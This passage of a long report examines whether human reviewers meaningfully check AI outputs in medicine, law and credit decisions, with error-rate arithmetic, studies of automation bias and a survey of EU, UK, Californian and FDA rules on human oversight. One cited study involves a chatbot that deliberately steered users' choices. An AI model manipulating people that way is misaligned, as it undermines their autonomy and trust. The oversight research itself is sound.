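Something similar seems to have happened with the fetal ultrasound images. A standard measure of the readers' ability to tell normal from abnormal images rose from 68.9% to 90.0% with AI, even though they followed the AI in most of the cases where it missed an abnormality. The AI was wrong in only 12% of cases, so its help in the others far outweighed the harm from its errors.

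The overall result matters most for patients, and it gives hospitals good reason to adopt a system like the one in MASAI. But testing whether the human reviewer is a real check requires a comparison with the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields that allowed this comparison. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

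Trials with language models in medicine have mostly fitted this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians did benefit from AI in a later trial on managing patients' care and in the Everett trial, but did not automatically outperform the AI alone in either. These results contradict what *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a human and a computer together outperform either alone.

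Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians write management plans for six cases each, with and without AI. Physicians did better with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, largely because they left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. The physicians had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, so their review could have improved on its plans.

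A reviewer can therefore fail by rejecting good outputs as well as by trusting bad ones. At the invented clinic, 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. Suppose a sceptical physician catches a third of them, about 17. If the same physician wrongly changes 2% of the 950 good drafts, that introduces 19 errors, and the patients would have been slightly better off without the review.

### Reviewing drafts in everyday practice

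Much of the AI output that clinicians now review is drafts, such as notes that software writes after listening to a consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well people check such text. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether the error was a wrong statement or an omission. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

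Human review has worked much better in some settings. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Part of the difference may be that speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly. The same paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Biro's physicians found them about as hard to identify as other errors, so the evidence on omissions is mixed.

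Surveys and usage data show that many clinicians do more than approve what AI writes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI to write notes. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the notes, and 41% corrected nearly all of them. But 16% corrected a tenth or less, and a survey can count only the errors that doctors noticed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. An edit may correct a dangerous mistake or only shorten a long message, so the edit rate doesn't show how often clinicians caught errors.

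Machines that record electrocardiograms have long printed a suggested diagnosis, and they sometimes wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted this wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. So the clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the errors, far more than reviewers did in most experiments with newer AI. They could look at the tracing, and had presumably learned to read one without the machine's suggestion.

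### Can reviewers lose the skill they need?

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may lose the ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

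If the doctors really had become less skilled, that would be a problem for the learned intermediary doctrine. Courts treat expertise as something a physician acquires and keeps, but a product that erodes its user's expertise would gradually remove the safeguard its maker relies on, without any change to the physician's licence.

The study cannot establish that using AI eroded the doctors' skill. Patients were not assigned at random, so those examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. Three months is also a short period, and nobody knows whether the decline lasted. Doctors may have just paid less attention without their usual prompts. Patients may still be better off with the technology overall. In a randomized trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors using AI found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. A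 loss of unaided skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or misses something, and reviewers are there to catch what it misses.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Legal citations should be among the easiest AI outputs to check, because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers suing an airline nonetheless filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT. The lawyers vouched for the cases when the court asked about them, and the judge imposed sanctions.

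*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) lists many later examples. A senior Australian barrister apologized for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. Professional bodies had issued extensive guidance by 2026, but the Fifth Circuit was still dealing with the problem that year in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

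These lawyers met most of the conditions that courts set for an intermediary. They had a licence, a duty to the client and the court, full authority to change the draft, and personal liability for what they signed. The error was also easy to find, yet they did not look up the cases. Restrepo and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of accurate text encourages a lawyer to relax just before the fabrication appears. This is plausible, but their mathematical account of why models fabricate uses a deliberately simplified model.

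The cases show that even errors that are easy to catch can get through if the reviewer does not check at all. They do not show how often lawyers fail to check, because when a lawyer finds an invented citation and deletes it, nobody else hears about it.

Reviewers also do not always correct the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts rated teaching videos with the help of an AI judge whose ratings included planted errors. The experts agreed with a planted error less than with a correct rating 77% of the time, so they often sensed a problem. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after wrong AI outputs (21%) than after correct ones (17%). Some may have had nothing to revise because their own ratings were already correct. That explanation does not apply to a reviewer correcting a draft, because an error stays in the draft unless the reviewer changes it.

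### Price's argument and a reply

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price argues that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared to ensure that AI works safely for the patient in front of them. They lack time, they come to trust a system that is usually right, and many trained before medical AI existed. Often no suitable expert is available. Price's example is a tool that can do some of an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist has to check every result, the tool is of little use to a clinic without one. Toro-Tobon adds that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

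A defender of human review could argue that much of the evidence against clinicians comes from artificial conditions. Researchers planted far more errors than a good system makes, and participants knew that no patient would suffer. In MASAI, where radiologists had a well-defined task and could inspect each mark on the image, women did at least as well as under standard screening. The electrocardiogram and speech recognition studies suggest that people can catch most errors of some kinds. On this view, clinicians can check AI, and hospitals should give them enough time and outputs they can verify.

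The reply is persuasive about what clinicians can do, but it does not refute most of Price's argument. Price would keep clinicians involved, and in the Michigan Law interview asks hospitals to decide what the human is there for, help that person do it well, and monitor how well the human and the AI perform together. MASAI's researchers did much of this. The physician who approves 120 draft renewals an hour has no such support, so good results in Swedish breast screening do not justify presuming that this physician catches errors.

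The reply also doesn't help where no expert is available, because the choice there may be between no AI and AI without a reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, without a specialist reading the images at the point of care. It detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. A patient can judge whether those figures are good enough, and a developer selling such a system could not claim that a specialist was supposed to catch its errors.

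## How to measure and improve a reviewer

The learned intermediary doctrine contains no measure of how well an intermediary does the job. Whether a reviewer of AI improves the final decisions depends largely on three numbers: the AI's error rate (e), the reviewer's detection rate (d) and the false override rate (f), which is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes.

### When review reduces errors

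A reviewer lets some of the AI's errors through and adds some new ones. If every justified override yields the right answer, the share of outputs that are wrong after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the share would be e. Review therefore reduces errors only when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, that is, when the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil.

Suppose the physician at the invented clinic group corrects 40% of the wrong drafts and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. The current system gets 5% of drafts wrong, and the developer later releases a version that gets only 1% wrong. For 10,000 drafts, the results are:

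| | Current system (5% wrong) | New version (1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the physician corrects | 200 | 40 |
| Errors the physician introduces | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong after review | 395 | 159 |

The physician is a real check on the current system but makes the new version's decisions worse. Review improves decisions only when the system's error rate is above f/(d + f), or about 2.4%. The physician hasn't changed, so a court that looked only at training, licence and authority would treat both reviews alike. Patients are still better off with the new version, even after the unhelpful review.

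False overrides matter more as a system improves. With the new version, a physician who caught every error but still changed 1% of the good drafts would leave 99 drafts wrong, almost as many as with no review. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of observations, close to the error rate at which this physician's review would stop reducing errors.

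The formula also explains why review added errors in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. At their detection rate and a false override rate of about 10%, the physicians would have corrected as many errors as they introduced only if the AI had been wrong about 24% of the time, but it was wrong in 12.5% of decisions.

A reviewer may notice a bad draft and replace it with another wrong answer. If the clinic's physician changed 40% of the current system's wrong drafts but fixed only three-quarters of those, 445 answers would end up wrong instead of 395, and the break-even point would rise to 3.2%.

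### Why acceptance rates mislead

A clinic group usually doesn't know which drafts were wrong, so it cannot calculate d and f from its records. It can easily see the acceptance rate. With the current system, the physician changes 295 of 10,000 drafts, so the acceptance rate is 97.05%.

A colleague who changed 295 drafts at random would have the same acceptance rate. On average, the colleague would correct about 15 of the 500 errors and spoil about 280 good drafts, leaving about 766 wrong. The clinic's dashboard would not distinguish this colleague, who increases errors by about half, from the physician who removes a fifth of them.

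A real system, RisCanvi, has almost the same acceptance rate. Officials in Catalonia use it to assess whether prison inmates will reoffend. According to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), the officials agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The system does not show officials the 18% figure. This is a reason to worry about the review, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings and a rating can be reasonable even if the inmate never reoffends.

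### When some errors cost more than others

So far, a missed error and a false override have counted equally. If a missed error does more harm, review can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors. With the new version, the physician corrects 40 drafts and spoils 99, so review reduces total harm only if a missed error is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a false override. That ratio is plausible if most false overrides merely delay a renewal by a day, but less so if they halve the dose of a drug the patient needs.

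The reviewer's time also matters. Reviewing 10,000 drafts at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. With the current system, that review prevents 105 errors, so each error avoided takes about 48 minutes of a physician's time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to an AI model that checks drafts of companies' financial statements. Looking up one line takes three minutes, and missing an error loses ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 4.5%. The model caught every planted error with nine lookups and about a third with one, roughly twice as many as one random lookup would have caught. By the same arithmetic, that single lookup is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 1.6%, so a brief check can be useful even when errors are fairly rare if the reviewer knows where to look.

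### Sensitivity and suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by becoming better at recognising them or by overriding more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments based on uncertain evidence, separates the two. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion*, or response bias, is how much evidence of a problem the person needs before acting. Simple accuracy measures often mix sensitivity and criterion together (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

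Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who oversee AI. The standard formulas are:

- sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)
- criterion = −½[z(d) + z(f)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The clinic's physician has a sensitivity of about 2.1. The colleague who overrides at random changes right and wrong drafts at the same rate, so that colleague's sensitivity is zero.

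Suppose a manager tells the physician to be more suspicious, and the detection rate rises from 40% to 60%. If the physician's sensitivity stays the same, the theory predicts that the false override rate will rise from 1% to about 3.4%. With the current system, the physician would then miss 200 errors and introduce about 327, for a total of 527, compared with 500 without review. Patients would be better off without the review, even though the physician would catch 50% more errors than before.

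The best criterion depends on the error rate, e, and on how harmful missed errors and false overrides are. If both are equally harmful, the physician should override a draft only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one. That ratio is 19 for the current system and 99 for the new version. A physician with the same sensitivity who adjusted perfectly to the new version would correct about 12 of its 100 errors and introduce about six, so the physician would no longer do harm but would hardly help. If a missed error were ten times as harmful as a false override, both ratios would fall to a tenth, and the physician should override much more readily.

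Langer and colleagues point out that the task, the system and the person can all affect sensitivity and response bias. They extend the theory to unfair outputs, though researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count an output as an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers must be able to notice the relevant cues, which a badly designed screen or a lack of time can prevent. At the clinic, putting the latest kidney test next to the dose should raise sensitivity, while an instruction to "review carefully" may only change response bias.

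The same problem arises when an AI system reviews. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy for AI judges that overlooked omissions in clinical notes, including changing the instructions and having the judges vote several times. Each remedy changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but none made them usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to AI overseers that read an account of how another system reached its answer. A longer account might make errors harder to spot, or it might make the overseer reject more answers, whether right or wrong, and these problems need different remedies.

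### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure the detection rate by planting errors among the outputs. At the clinic, the software would occasionally show the physician a draft with a deliberately wrong dose, record the response and stop the draft before it reached a pharmacy.

A test that counts only caught errors favours reviewers who object to everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors. The clinic could include correct drafts with unusual doses, such as one for a patient who needs twice the normal amount.

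*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a test without this safeguard. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system that questioned every sentence could have scored 100. The test still showed where the systems were weak, because the seven errors that none of them found were all omissions. We don't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and a clinic would face the same doubt about its planted doses.

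It also matters whether the test records the reviewer's doubts or the final decision. The education experts in *EduPanel* marked 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs as wrong. If they had overridden every output they doubted, they would have overridden as many correct outputs as wrong ones when the AI was wrong about 19% of the time. But they seldom revised their own ratings, so a test of their doubts alone would have overstated the protection they offered.

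Small tests give very uncertain results. If a physician catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If the physician catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33–47%. If the clinic planted one error in every 100 drafts, a physician would need about 167 hours of review to see 200 planted errors. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but physicians who come to expect them may be more alert than usual.

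The false override rate is even harder to estimate because it is so low. Suppose the clinic checks 100 correct drafts and the physician changed none of them. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would put the break-even point at 7% instead of 2.4%. If the system gets 5% of drafts wrong, the clinic could not tell whether the physician's review was helping. It would need to check many more drafts, and somebody reliable would have to establish the right answer for each one.

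### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking reviewers for their judgment before showing them the AI's assessment can protect that judgment. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. In the third case, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had.

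Most of this advantage disappeared when the participants who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% then gave the correct answer, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging first was also a disadvantage in the two cases where the AI was right. Before seeing its assessment, 35.1% of those who judged first got both cases correct, compared with 63.2% of the other group, who had already seen it.

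The participants were laypeople, but the physicians in the dermatology experiment also committed to an answer first, and wrong advice still misled them. An early judgment seems to help only if something stops the reviewer from abandoning it too easily.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that keeps the early judgment. A person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In simulations using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and colonoscopies, the procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

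But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice. When a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, people receiving advice kept their answer 80% of the time, but tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and tiebreakers accepted its correct answers about twice as often as people receiving advice did. An organisation that looked only at the detection rate would have chosen the method that was less accurate overall.

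Suppose each decision at the clinic has only two possible answers and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. As in the earlier example, a physician deciding alone is right 90% of the time, and the current system is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 renewals, both would be wrong on five, and they would disagree on 140. If a second physician decided those 140, 14 of the decisions would be wrong, for a total of 19 errors instead of the system's 50. Berger and colleagues found that people tend to make mistakes in the same cases as the AI, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

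The main drawback is the labour required. Physicians would have to decide all 1,000 renewals without seeing a draft, which would remove most of the reason for buying the software. In the datasets, 22–49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. The method is more practical where two experts already examine every case. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. This halved the number of independent human readings and preserved cancer detection, but 38% more cases needed arbitration.

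### Making reviewers stop and think

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance, for example by delaying the AI's advice or by making people answer before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not, so a hospital could not expect every reviewer to benefit equally.

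These designs can also make people reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that participants in the 2021 experiment relied less on the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. The false override rate rose along with the detection rate, which could make review worse when the AI is usually right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A physician who has to answer a question 120 times an hour will probably learn to answer it without thinking.

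Later experiments were less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered choices they accepted from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Resisting manipulation is also a different task from checking a dose. The paper cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing designs failed to counter biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

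Changing the form of the AI's output worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged information about the case, their decisions remained unbiased. The clinic's software could report that a patient's kidney function has fallen and leave the dose to the physician, but the physician would then lose the benefit of correct dose suggestions.

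### Warnings, training and signs of uncertainty

The simplest remedy is a warning on the screen. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students, who diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. The students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. They were already reluctant to follow the AI, so there was little overreliance for a warning to reduce. Both diagnoses also fitted the cases, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the result does not support relying on the kind of general warning that La Forest thought inadequate for serious dangers.

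Training has not been a reliable safeguard either. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of training and of confidence scores have been inconsistent across studies. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled the AI-trained physicians. Only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger than the average effect. Neither trial compared physicians warned about automation bias itself with physicians who were not.

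More specific signals look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

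The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because a physician can't use an average to tell which case to doubt. The traffic light is also a second AI check, so part of the improvement may come from the three extra models. A physician who learned to trust green lights could miss a mistake that all the models made.

### Explanations and better screens

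The form of an explanation affects whether it helps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with no real explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons for each. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

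The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to follow the advice, but their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, much like those who saw no explanation (25–31%). Radiologists who saw the list followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often, in 63–80% of cases. Compared with an unexplained answer, step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mainly because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned (80% of cases instead of 75%), and because radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its correct answers. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group.

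A clearer screen can save reviewers time without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display for checking AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is useful, but the extra confidence could be harmful if it leads a manager to give reviewers more cases.

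### More time for each decision

There is little direct evidence on workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists who used AI with and without time pressure. In about 7% of cases, they gave up a correct judgment of their own for the AI's wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to move their answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. There were few such cases, so the study could have missed an effect on frequency. The result does not show that a lighter caseload would raise the detection rate.

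Even if it did, the gain would take a lot of the physician's time. Suppose the clinic gave its physician two and a half minutes per draft instead of 30 seconds, and the detection rate doubled to 80% while the false override rate stayed at 1%. With the current system, 195 of 10,000 drafts would end up wrong instead of 395. The longer review would take an extra 333 hours, or 100 minutes for each additional error avoided. Whether that is a good use of a physician's time may depend on whether the errors are overdoses or trivial mistakes.

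The clinic could reduce the cost by giving the extra time only to patients for whom the system often fails, such as those with declining kidney function. To test the assumption that detection would double, a clinic that already plants errors could randomly assign some physicians to the longer reviews and compare their detection and false override rates with those of physicians who still have 30 seconds.

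## Legal tests of meaningful human review

The learned intermediary doctrine gives the clinic group no reason to run that experiment. Most newer laws on automated decisions don't either, but they define what a person must do before a review counts. Legislators needed a definition because many of these laws apply only when a machine decides alone, and an organisation could otherwise escape them by having somebody click "approve".

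### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

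In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators wrote that organisations cannot avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies a machine's assessments without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

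The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

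HeartWise made a similar argument in Alabama and defeated the negligence claim. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer has no duty to warn the patient because the physician decides, whereas a company in SCHUFA's position has duties to the applicant because the bank relies heavily on it.

The Court of Justice did not define how much reliance is too much, and its test concerns influence, not accuracy. A loan officer who overrode one score in ten at random would influence many decisions and probably make them worse.

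In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The change could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the rewrite. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on one, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22's original wording therefore still applies.

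### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as an obligation, not a way to avoid other rules. Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system.

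The developer must also enable reviewers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too heavily on the output. The article's term for this is automation bias. The courts in the learned intermediary cases did not use that concept, although Sullivan came close when he wrote that advertising could influence an informed doctor subconsciously. A reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it, so the provision might achieve little if a developer could comply by putting a warning on the screen. The general warning that Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students had no detectable effect.

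Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law may waive this for police and border authorities. If each reviewer catches 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept a wrong match 36% of the time, compared with 60% for one reviewer. If each also wrongly rejects 1% of right matches, together they will reject about 2%. The benefit will be smaller if the same resemblance misleads both reviewers.

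A separate provision requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it. The provision also mentions "necessary support", which a regulator could read to include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on how many outputs a person may review in an hour.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless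 their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff sufficiently understood AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

If the renewals software were a high-risk medical device sold in Germany, its developer would have until August 2028 to design a screen that let physicians oversee it effectively. A version already on sale could keep its batch-approval button for longer, unless the developer significantly changed the design.

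### The British and Californian definitions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's own copy of Article 22 with rules that took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the law moved from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

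Parliament left the word "meaningful" largely to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
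- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of their involvement. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

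That requirement could discourage an arrangement that might help patients. In an earlier example, the clinic's physician quickly scanned a list of 100 stable patients to leave more time for 20 difficult ones. Under the draft guidance, the 100 renewals would probably count as automated decisions. British law allows many automated decisions, but those that use health data need a special justification, such as the patient's explicit consent. The clinic might therefore find it simpler to spend the same 30 seconds on every draft.

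The ICO has evidence that employers overstate how much humans review their software's output. It gathered information from 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Many described their recruitment software as supporting human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice (Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). The reviews were often "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied" (Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*), which job applicants would not have known.

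The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the guidance in May, but the text was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts would have to consider in relevant cases.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have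 the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business whose reviewers meet these conditions falls outside the rules. An earlier draft from the CPPA, California's privacy agency, would also have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer treats as the primary factor. This test was close to the one in the SCHUFA judgment. The agency dropped the test, so a Californian lender may rely heavily on a score as long as somebody with the right knowledge and authority analyses it first. According to another article in the National Law Review, fairly senior staff will probably do the reviewing. California's privacy statute exempts most medical information that health-privacy laws already protect, so these rules would seldom apply to the clinic's renewals.

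### A basis the clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also needs to define human review, in its case to decide which clinical software it regulates. Under a 2016 statute, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

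The FDA explained these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates when the agency is likely to intervene. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the patients the software is meant for, the data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has performed. The guidance excludes software for urgent decisions, because a clinician in an emergency may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The 2026 revision is more lenient than the previous version toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

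Xu argues that large language models fail the condition in three ways. The real basis for a model's recommendation is a series of calculations that no clinician can inspect, and the explanation it writes afterwards is just more output. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. A single confident recommendation also hides the model's uncertainty.

The first point seems too strict, because a physician can check a dose against the patient's test results and the drug's label without knowing how the model arrived at it. Xu's point about citations is harder to answer, because checking every source may take longer than making the decision without the software.

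The FDA's condition has a different limitation, which is that it applies to what the software makes possible, regardless of how the clinician uses it. The renewals software could display everything a physician needs and stay outside FDA regulation even if the physician approved every draft without reading it.

### Two lawsuits about health insurance

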